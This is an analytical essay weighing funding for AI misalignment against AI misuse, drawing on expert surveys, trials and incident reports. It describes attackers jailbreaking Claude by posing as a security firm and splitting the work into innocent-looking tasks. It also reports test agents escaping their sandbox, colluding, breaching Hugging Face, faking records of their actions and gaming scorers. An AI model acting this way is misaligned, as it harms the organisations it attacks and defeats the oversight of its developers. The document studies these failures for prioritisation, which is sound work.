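For policy, Ngo thought that who is involved in a threat matters more than whether a human or a machine started it. Publishing AI models openly looks dangerous if terrorists are the main source of biological weapons, but he said that military programmes have probably made most of the worst ones. States will have powerful AI whether or not companies publish it, and open models might help everyone else defend themselves. Likewise, a misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that a major military has deployed widely. He suggested using the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately, and sorting these coalitions by size. People who fear small coalitions worry about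 decentralised AI, while those who fear large ones worry about centralisation.

If he is right about the technical work, analysts undervalue a project that serves both problems when they score it under only one. In the version of the example where misuse means developers' safeguards, another million does 0.0025 units of good on misalignment and 0.002 on misuse. A monitoring project that is 60% as good as a specialist project at each task would do 0.0027 units in total, more than either specialist project. With the original, broad definition of misuse, it would do about 0.0016, less than the alignment project.

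The analogies are weaker where the remedy depends on a guilty person, since identity checks and prison sentences have no counterpart for a system that went wrong in training. Ngo also replaced one boundary with another. He admitted he had no clear classification of coalitions, and anyone scoring small coalitions against large ones would still have to decide where to divide them.

### Problems that fit neither category

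Some people in AI safety point out that several large problems would remain even if researchers solved alignment and companies stopped criminals from using their systems. Competition could still push developers to release systems too early, because a company that pauses to apply a known safety method may fall behind one that does not. Whoever first has AI that can do most human work might gain lasting military, economic and political dominance. And if AI systems produce all the wealth, most people will have nothing to bargain with. Universal basic income is the usual answer, but its advocates rarely explain why a government would keep paying citizens whose work it no longer needs, or why the countries that host AI companies would share the money with other countries.

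One could classify these problems as misuse, but the usual work against misuse would do little to reduce them. People who write about AI risk may also wrongly overlook them, because companies and governments do much of the writing and it is awkward for them to describe dangers in which they are the wrongdoers.

Whether the concentration of wealth from AI counts as a misalignment problem depends on what a system should be aligned with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung separate the technical question of how to give AI particular goals from the ethical question of which goals it should have. If alignment means obeying the developer, solving it does not stop the developer from keeping all the wealth. If it means acting in everyone's interest, solving it would also solve much of the economic problem, because the systems could share out what they produced without any human controlling the economy.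 An analyst who prefers the second meaning can rate misalignment as larger in scale but must also rate it as less tractable, since most current alignment research concerns only the technical question.

Adding the leftover problems to misuse has a similar effect. If they are worth 6 units, the scale of misuse rises from 4 to 10. With tractability still at 10%, misalignment's lead falls from 12.5 times to 5 times, even though nobody has proposed a new way to spend money on reducing misuse.

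### What consistent definitions rescue

Defenders of the framework can correctly reply that a boundary is only a way of classifying work. A million dollars for a particular research group does the same good whether the analyst files the group under misalignment, AI safety or computer science. The framework's arithmetic gives the same answer under each boundary, provided she adjusts scale, tractability and spending together and evaluates the same donation.

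The advice to work on misalignment because few people do is in a worse position. It has to specify the work, but it names only a category and leaves the researcher to choose a job within it. If she joins a company team that makes a chatbot follow formatting instructions, she is working on misalignment in the broad sense, but the 12.5 is not an estimate of what she would achieve there.

Allowing for indirect effort under solvability also settles much of the dispute over commercial training. 80,000 Hours holds that counting all effort, weighted by usefulness, should give roughly the same answer as counting only direct effort, if done consistently. Suppose commercial work contributes as much against dangerous misalignment as another $200 million of research would. Counting all $400 million gives 10 × 5% ÷ 400 = 0.00125 units per million. If an analyst counts only the direct $200 million, doubling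 it raises useful effort from $400 million to $600 million, which solves 2.9% of the problem and gives 0.00146 units per million. The 17% difference is negligible beside the other uncertainties.

So nobody has to decide whether training with human feedback counts as alignment work. But the analyst still has to estimate how useful it is, and now has to include that estimate in solvability, which 80,000 Hours describes as typically the hardest factor to score. An expert who forgets the commercial work will answer 5% instead of 2.9%, and nobody will be able to see the error in the final score.

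### Comparing projects instead of problems

Another response is to stop ranking problems. Linsefors and Amber Dawn (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, suggested asking instead how much money goes to a particular solution. People spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction pays for ways to feed people if the winter comes, such as foods that grow without sunlight. They noted that the choice of level is arbitrary because every solution brings a problem of its own. Mass vaccination is a solution to disease, but distributing the vaccine is a problem with several solutions.

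They also showed how easily the counting goes wrong at this level. They gave protecting rainforests as a neglected solution to climate change, but a commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as such natural solutions. Another commenter warned that when a solution is neglected but its problem is not, people have probably looked at the solution and had a reason to pass it over. This commenter was interviewing at a start-up that works on an unusual kind of biosensor, which had almost no competitors among firms using the same technology but a great many among firms selling tests.

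Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented, argued that the choice of cause usually matters more than the choice of solution. By his account of GiveWell's estimates, giving cash to very poor people does something like 100 times as much direct good as consumption in rich countries, and malaria nets do over 1,000 times as much. Deciding to help the poor therefore multiplies the good done by about 100, and choosing nets over cash multiplies it by about another 10. This is a good argument about causes that are far apart, but misalignment and misuse are close together. In the invented example, the gap between safeguards and other work against misuse (19 to 1) was wider than the gap between the two problems.

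A donor comparing two proposals can therefore set aside most of the boundary disputes. She needs to know what each project would achieve and who would otherwise fund it, but she doesn't need to decide whether detecting backdoors is work on misuse or misalignment. But direct estimates are weakest where the work is most uncertain. 80,000 Hours developed its framework partly because ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is hard for original research and political advocacy, and much of the work against misalignment and power concentration is one or the other.

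People choosing a career have less to compare. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Linsefors and Amber Dawn that causes are just clusters of solutions, and that one can draw the line wherever it is useful. A grantmaker might choose clusters that one person can learn to judge. He thought a single solution was too narrow for someone planning ten or twenty years ahead, because the best ones will have changed by then. A student about to start a doctorate cannot score the projects that will exist when she finishes. She still needs an estimate for the whole field, and it should weight each kind of work by how likely she is to end up doing it, regardless of its share of today's spending.

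## Expert surveys and scoring exercises

Researchers have published several sets of expert ratings that can help with estimates for a whole field. None gives the scale, tractability and neglectedness of both misalignment and misuse in the units the formula needs, so an analyst has to work out what each set measures before using it.

### Ratings of neglect

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten research areas for students and researchers who were thinking of changing fields. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, rated how much contributions to each area would help to prevent an existential catastrophe. He also rated how neglected the area had been in 2015, how neglected it was in 2020 and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". By neglect he meant a lack of adequate technical progress, so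 his scores are not a count of resources. Six of the ten areas were these:

| Area (scores out of 10) | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

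The list does not include misuse. Preference learning, in which a system learns what a person wants, is close to conventional alignment research. Critch thought alignment research usually dealt with one person and one AI system, which he considered inadequate for a world with many of both. He rated accountability and computational social choice (ways of combining many people's preferences) much higher than preference learning. Both have more to do with preventing power concentration than with stopping terrorists.

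He based his neglect scores mostly on who would pay for the work. Technology companies cannot sell products that fail when conditions change, so he thought robustness to new conditions would never be neglected. Companies had no such reason to fund agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they decide. He estimated that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accounted for about half of the world's progress on it.

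Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network) and accountability looked almost equally good by Critch's 2020 scores. A student expecting to finish mid-decade had reason to prefer accountability, because Critch expected interpretability to become much less neglected by 2030. His forecast for preference learning has held up so far, since companies now spend heavily on training with human feedback. But his list omitted testing models for dangerous capabilities and monitoring AI agents, both of which experts ranked near the top five years later.

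Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, sorted research problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which includes defending computers against attack. Many of the problems concern both misuse and misalignment, so the grouping does not compare the two. For example, they wanted better anomaly detectors to catch both malicious users who try something new and models that deceive their overseers. They also noted that there was very little research on using deep learning for cybersecurity, although neural networks were rapidly learning to write code.

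Hendrycks later co-wrote a post explaining that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The paper is therefore a poor guide to how Hendrycks and his co-authors would have ranked extinction risks.

### Estimates of scale

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that it had happened in each of several ways.

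Three of the scenarios involved misalignment. In one, a single hostile system quickly became able to take over the world. In another, training accidentally taught many systems to seek influence, and they failed catastrophically. In the third, AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of the ones people cared about. The remaining scenarios were a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI, intentional misuse outside such a war, and "other".

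The median estimate was 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". Means can be added, so the three misalignment scenarios together come to 45% to 54%, which is 2.5 to 3.6 times the figure for misuse. If war counts as misuse, the ratio falls to between 1.25 and 1.8. Either way, if the catastrophes are equally bad, the difference in scale is at most slightly more than one point in 80,000 Hours' scoring system.

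Respondents disagreed more than the averages suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Answers typically differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points. The difference would have been about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different scenario. Respondents rated their confidence in their own answers at a median of 2, on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die).

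A commenter inferred from the results of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that work on cooperation would be about half as important as work on alignment. Clarke doubted that anyone could draw such conclusions, partly because research fields do not match scenarios one to one. For instance, better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. On the forum LessWrong, someone replying for the survey team conceded that the scenarios were not clearly exclusive and called the results mere "signposts".

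The respondents answered in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot that could write working code. 69% of them had already become less worried about the single-system scenario since entering the field. Their answers are best read as the opinions of people who had chosen to work on AI risk.

Survey estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–2014 survey of 550 people by Müller and Bostrom. Those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. People who thought the subject silly may not have replied.

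*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more recent exercise with 272 experts from around the world. The organisers used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. They asked which risks were most severe, who was most vulnerable to them and who was responsible for dealing with them. They note that few earlier surveys had systematically compared AI risks, such as misuse, with one another.

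Severity roughly corresponds to scale in the formula, but the other two questions do not measure tractability or neglectedness. The organisers also cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which recommends allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. That is a rule for dividing a whole budget rather than deciding where the next dollar should go. If returns are logarithmic, it gives the best split when every risk is equally tractable. In the invented example, where solving misalignment is worth 10 units and solving misuse is worth 4, it would give misalignment 71% of the money. Accounting for the difference in tractability reduced that share to 56%.

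### What $10 million would buy

There are fewer estimates of tractability than of scale or neglectedness. When Peter4444 looked for them in 2022, he found opinions about how hard alignment was, but nothing on misuse and no comparison of the two.

The closest substitute is a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them did so. For each area, they said on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements:

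- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements".

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. They did not sort the areas by type of risk, so the first column below is a rough classification.

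| Main concern | Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Fewest raters on either question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Misuse | Tests of hacking ability | 5 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Misuse | Estimating the cyber threat from advanced AI | 9 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Misuse | Defences against jailbreaks | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
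| Misuse | Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 62 | 3.60 | 2.80 | 5 |
| Misalignment | Tests for deception and scheming | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Misalignment | Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Misalignment | Deliberately misaligned models for study | 22 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 14 |
| Misalignment | Having AI systems debate before a human judge | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Misalignment | Training on feedback from other AI systems | 69 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 10 |

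Neither misalignment nor misuse comes out ahead in the survey. For both, ways of measuring a danger rank near the top, and many ways of removing it rank much lower. The two misuse remedies in the table have an average promise score of 11.1. The survey's five methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check, a central part of alignment research, average 11.8. The survey's wording may partly explain why measurement ranks higher, because a new test is the kind of "measurable" advance that $10 million can produce in two years.

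The ranks also depend on very few people. If one of the three people who rated the weapons tests area had scored it one point lower on each question, it would have dropped from 2nd to 14th.

This tractability differs from the tractability in the formula. In the invented example, $10 million would increase spending on misalignment by 5% but spending on misuse by only 0.5%. An expert who bases her rating on what $10 million would add to existing work has therefore already allowed for crowding, and an analyst who then multiplies that rating by neglectedness counts it twice. Another expert may read the same statement as a question about whether the problem can be solved at all, in which case the analyst should multiply by neglectedness. The published averages combine ratings from respondents who may have read the statement differently.

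The answers would also change with the amount of funding assumed. Respondents rated controls on access to a model's weights 4.75 for importance, but only 2.75 for tractability with $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such security work needs larger and longer programmes, so it might appeal more to a government than to a small foundation.

The ratings also cannot show how many times better one area is than another. An area that averages 4 out of 5 is not necessarily twice as good as one that averages 2, because the ratings measure agreement with a statement. The highest promise score is only 4.6 times the lowest, whereas 80,000 Hours' scores can imply 10,000-fold differences. Because severe harm is defined by a threshold, an expert who thinks that misuse could kill thousands and that misalignment could kill everyone can give both the top rating.

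Most invitations went to people who had written papers on the listed topics, and respondents chose which categories to rate. As a result, mostly different people scored weapons tests and debate, and an area with generous raters ranks higher. O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own research, because the replies were anonymous. Of those who gave their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy. The list deliberately left out law and governance, which the Center for AI Safety's models of field-building also omit.

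Methods for limiting power concentration were on the list, but they and every other accountability topic got too few ratings to rank. This fits Critch's view that accountability would stay neglected, but it is weak evidence, because all six fairness topics also got too few ratings and he had expected fairness to attract plenty of work.

### Adding uncertain scores

Good ratings can still give a wrong total. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* (St Jules, 2020) describes two errors that people can make with logarithmic scores.

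One mistake is to average the scores when a factor is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a problem's scale is 1 billion units and a 90% chance that it is 1 million. The expected scale is about 101 million. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 2 million, which is 50 times too low, or 3.4 points too low in 80,000 Hours' scoring system. This underrates problems that are probably small but might be enormous.

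The other error is to ignore correlation between the factors. In finm's two-puzzle example, the harder puzzle had the bigger prize, so multiplying the averages gave too high an answer. Multiplying the averages gives too low an answer if a problem is easier to solve in the cases where it is bigger. St Jules suggested that the power of future AI systems might affect both the scale and the solvability of the alignment problem.

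The figures in the invented example could be averages of this kind. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with 2 units at stake and a doubling of effort solving 9% of the problem, or hard, with 18 units at stake and a doubling solving 1%. The averages are 10 units and 5%, as in the example. Suppose also that scale and tractability rise together for misuse, perhaps because AI that makes pathogens easier to design also makes vaccines easier to design. If misuse is equally likely to have 2 units at stake and a doubling solving 4%, or 6 units and 16%, the averages are again those in the example, 4 units and 10%.

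| Method | Scale × tractability, misalignment | Scale × tractability, misuse | Misalignment's lead if it is ten times as neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each factor, then multiply | 0.50 | 0.40 | 12.5 to 1 |
| Average each logarithmic score, then add | 0.18 | 0.28 | 6.5 to 1 |
| Multiply within each case, then average | 0.18 | 0.52 | 3.5 to 1 |

Only the last row gives the expected value. Averaging the scores happens to give the right value for misalignment, because the product is 0.18 in both cases, but barely half the right value for misuse. With the correlations reversed, the correct lead would have been larger than 12.5. St Jules showed that the error has no fixed upper limit, although it tends to be small when the factors are not very uncertain.

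Logarithmic scores also cannot represent harm, since a negative number has no logarithm. An analyst who thinks some alignment work might do more harm than good by making misuse easier has to average the harms and benefits before converting them to a score.

When a commenter asked for a case in which these errors had led an organisation to a wrong decision, St Jules could not give one. He worried more about analyses that individuals write alone than about those of organisations, which usually get more review. He proposed giving each factor a range of values, checking whether a plausible correlation could change the ranking, and if so calculating the expected product directly.

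Surveys could collect linked answers, so that each respondent's rating of a field's importance stays connected to their rating of its tractability. O'Brien and colleagues averaged each rating across respondents before multiplying the two averages, which loses that connection. Multiplying each respondent's ratings before averaging would preserve it, but would also preserve the halo effect, in which someone who admires a field rates it too highly on everything.

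## Experiments and real incidents

Some evidence about the two risks does not depend on experts' ratings. Since mid-2025, researchers have tested whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology and whether AI agents can do alignment research. Companies have also described two attacks in which AI systems did most of the hacking. An analyst can use these results to check her estimates of scale and tractability, but each arose under unusual conditions.

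### Novices in a laboratory

Many fears about AI and biological weapons assume that a model can give an untrained person a virologist's skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Both groups received no instruction and attempted five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

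The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

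The trial helps in estimating the scale of misuse. If the yearly chance of an untrained person causing a catastrophe with a pathogen is 0.1% without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by the pooled ratio, then AI adds 0.04 percentage points at the central estimate and 0.16 at the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, AI lowers the chance. Someone who read only the trial's main result would conclude that AI adds no risk.

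The main result is weak evidence because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should now put the doubling at about 40%. Someone who initially thought a tripling and no effect were equally likely should now put the tripling at about 22%.

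The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder. But it used models from mid-2025, and two stronger ones became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also doesn't cover people who already have training. They can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so a biologist with bad intentions might gain more from AI than a novice does.

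### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case of deliberate misuse. In September 2025 the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models to try to break into the computers of about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days and warned the affected organisations.

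If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That would increase the scale of misuse even if no single attack became more damaging. The actual increase was probably smaller because the operators had to check Claude's findings, which it often exaggerated and sometimes invented.

The report cannot show how many of the intrusions would have happened without Claude. A state-sponsored group presumably had other ways of breaking into computers. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now mount similar attacks, but this campaign was not the work of such a group. The company could also see only what people did with Claude, so it doesn't know about attackers who used other models or escaped its notice.

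Later reports do not show whether misuse is growing. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, attaches 37 group labels to Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) and one to the earlier report on the espionage campaign. But the earlier report covered a single campaign, and a company that searches harder will find more offenders.

The campaign gives mixed evidence on tractability. The operators got around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Their sustained activity gave them away, which suggests that monitoring accounts over time can catch people whom refusals miss, though in this case only after some of the break-ins.

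### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, although nobody had told them to. The test measured hacking ability by having each agent break into a particular program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

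Two outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

In July, Fortune (2026) had described the agents as looking for answers to the test and simply completing a task, but Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside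 their task and joined anyway, although a few refused.

The incident is stronger evidence about the scale of misalignment than a staged test, because nobody designed the situation to provoke an attack on another company. The agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, mostly small trials of a method for deceiving the scorer.

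The incident does not show whether such agents would do more serious harm in other circumstances, a question OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which is very different from seeking control over people. About 95% of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The rest were copies of a public model, running without its usual filter against hacking.

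The incident also bears on tractability, though most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. When the company later tested its models with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It also found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring was not running on the original test. The outside investigators did not assess these safeguards, and it is easier to catch an attack after studying it.

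If OpenAI's figures are roughly right, the company could have prevented much of the harm with methods it already had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An internal team had noticed some of the forbidden messages and internet access in late May. A rule requiring someone to stop the test might have made a difference, but another alignment researcher outside the company probably would not have. OpenAI has since introduced such rules and moved staff to safety work, as one would expect of a company whose own systems had been damaged.

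A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring if use grows. A company that runs 100 times as many agents, each with a hundredth of the chance of attacking something, should expect the same number of attacks.

### From incidents to the chance of a catastrophe

Neither attack killed anyone, and no AI catastrophe has happened, but such a short record is little evidence that both risks are small. Three years would pass without a catastrophe 97% of the time if the chance were 1% a year, and 73% of the time if it were 10% a year. Three years without one therefore favour the lower figure by only about 1.3 to 1. Even if the chance were 63% a year, there would be a 5% probability of no catastrophe in three years. These calculations also assume that the chance stays the same, although the systems of 2026 can do much more than those of 2023.

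Counting small harms is not much better. Suppose 100 AI incidents a year each cause at least $1 million of damage, and a catastrophe means $10 trillion. If incidents ten times as large are ten times as rare, a catastrophe happens about once in 100,000 years. If incidents have to be a hundred times as large to be ten times as rare, it happens about once in 32 years. A year's data would probably distinguish these two patterns for incidents of up to about $100 million. The analyst would still have to assume, without data, that the pattern holds for damage 100,000 times greater. A takeover by misaligned systems might also happen differently from any smaller incident, and then no such pattern would predict it.

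Incidents can still change an estimate of scale, by an amount that can be roughly calculated. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that systems built with current methods will become catastrophically misaligned, and that something like the Hugging Face attack was 80% likely by now if they will and 40% likely if they won't. The attack should then raise her estimate from 20% to 33%, which adds less than half a point to the scale of misalignment in 80,000 Hours' scoring system. Even an incident that made her certain would raise the estimate only fivefold, adding 1.4 points, while a tenfold difference in neglectedness is worth two points.

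The same limits apply to misuse. But if her starting figure had been 0.1%, a single incident could in principle raise it a thousandfold. Incidents therefore matter most to people who had thought the danger very unlikely, and less to people who already work on it, many of whom would have predicted something similar.

Attention to an incident can also reduce the danger it reveals. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and held back some training afterwards. An analyst who raises her estimate of the danger because the agents misbehaved should lower it somewhat if she thinks the incident will make developers more careful.

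### Incidents that fit both categories

The Hugging Face attack looks like misalignment, since the agents did something nobody wanted. But CyberScoop reports that OpenAI judged it equally a failure of alignment and security, and a company can improve security without changing its models' aims. The outside investigators did not test whether OpenAI's filters against hacking would have stopped the attack, but they thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Companies build those filters mainly to stop customers from misusing models, so this is an example of the overlap that Ngo described.

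The espionage campaign was misuse, but Claude's tendency to make things up hindered the spies. It reported stolen credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Alignment research commonly aims to train models not to make things up, and such training would have made Claude more useful to the group. This is a small, real example of the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung described. Defenders also depend on models, so it is not a reason to prefer unreliable ones. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to analyse the data from its own investigation.

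Responsibility can be just as hard to assign. OpenAI asked its agents to hack in a test with fewer safeguards than its customers' systems have, and the agents hacked the wrong target. If an outsider had set up the same test hoping the agents would escape, most people would call it misuse, though the agents might have behaved identically.

### Automated research on known failures

One experiment relevant to tractability measured progress directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. They chose ten failures that people can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), power-seeking and inventing facts.

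For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and proposed training methods. Each method had about half an hour to train a small model on one specialised processor. A separate program scored the model on several tests of the failure and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see their scores and one another's results, but not the test questions. They stopped after 48 hours, or sooner if their scores stopped improving.

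For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never been told about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for closer study still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvements were partial. In the runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on sycophancy.

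Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. The difference in cost is clearer, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

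Two of the ten failures concern misuse, which allows a rare like-for-like comparison with misalignment. One is giving in to jailbreaks, and the other is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads. The agents had the same training time and kind of scoring for these two as for the other eight, and their leading methods for both also passed the hidden test. So the experiment gives no reason to think that measurable misalignment is easier or harder to fix than measurable misuse.

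The experiment covers only a small part of misuse, though. A model that resists jailbreaks can still help with tasks that look innocent, like those the spies gave Claude. Neither the experiment nor the biology trial, which had its filters off, measured how much harm the better refusals would prevent.

For misalignment, the main gap is in failures that nobody has identified. The agents improve a method by watching its score, so they cannot start until someone has built a test. Chen and colleagues say that new and rare failures are a problem, as are failures that appear only when an agent works for days. Half an hour of training and a quick test would miss most of these. The Hugging Face agents cheated, a behaviour researchers had known about for years, but hundreds of them also cooperated without authorisation, on a scale far beyond what OpenAI's existing tests had led it to expect. Chen and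 colleagues also did not check whether their improvements survive a long period of further training on other tasks.

Some alignment research also can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing work on such problems with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align. A small example comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One agent described an episode without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed that error but expected that they had missed others.

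Chen and colleagues' own agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods in the final results came from cheating, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

An analyst who wants to include the experiment in her estimates therefore needs to decide how much of each danger people can already measure. Suppose automated researchers make each doubling of effort four times as productive on measurable failures and change nothing else. In the invented example, a doubling solved 5% of misalignment and 10% of misuse. If half the danger from misuse is measurable, its figure rises to 25%. The figure for misalignment rises to 9.5% if 30% of its danger is measurable, but only to 5.75% if 5% is. Misalignment's lead, originally 12.5 to 1, then falls to 9.5 to 1 in the first case and 5.75 to 1 in the second.

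Those figures may overstate the value of grants, because agents cost $4 an hour and companies could do much of this work without grants. A foundation would probably add more by paying people to find failures that have no test yet. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of systems will show, and automatically turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test.

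## Counts of people and money

The impact of a new misalignment grant depends partly on how much others already spend on the problem, and that spending rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. Most published figures cover AI safety as a whole, so an analyst has to divide them between misalignment and misuse before using them.

### People

In 2022 about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, 300 of them in technical research. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. These estimates come from a list of 115 organisations and a guess at how many people at each work on AI safety.

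The list measures AI safety organisations better than it measures work on AI safety. It showed ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there put the number at about 18 and added that the list left out many academics and Chinese groups. It showed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. The list also doesn't separate misalignment from misuse. It classifies only about 20 technical staff under AI security, but people who study jailbreaks or test models for dangerous abilities appear under other headings.

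Company staff are even harder to count. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working on AI safety at four companies, or 3.4% of their employees, including around 200 at OpenAI. The 2025 list had only 25 people at OpenAI, 15 in technical research and 10 in governance. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many safety staff in six months, so most of the difference probably comes from what each count included.

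Technical staff had been increasing by 21% a year, but the field may now be growing much faster. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If a third of them stay, the field gains 670 to 830 people, more than all the technical researchers on the 2025 list. It is doubtful that employers can absorb them, because few senior researchers are available to supervise them.

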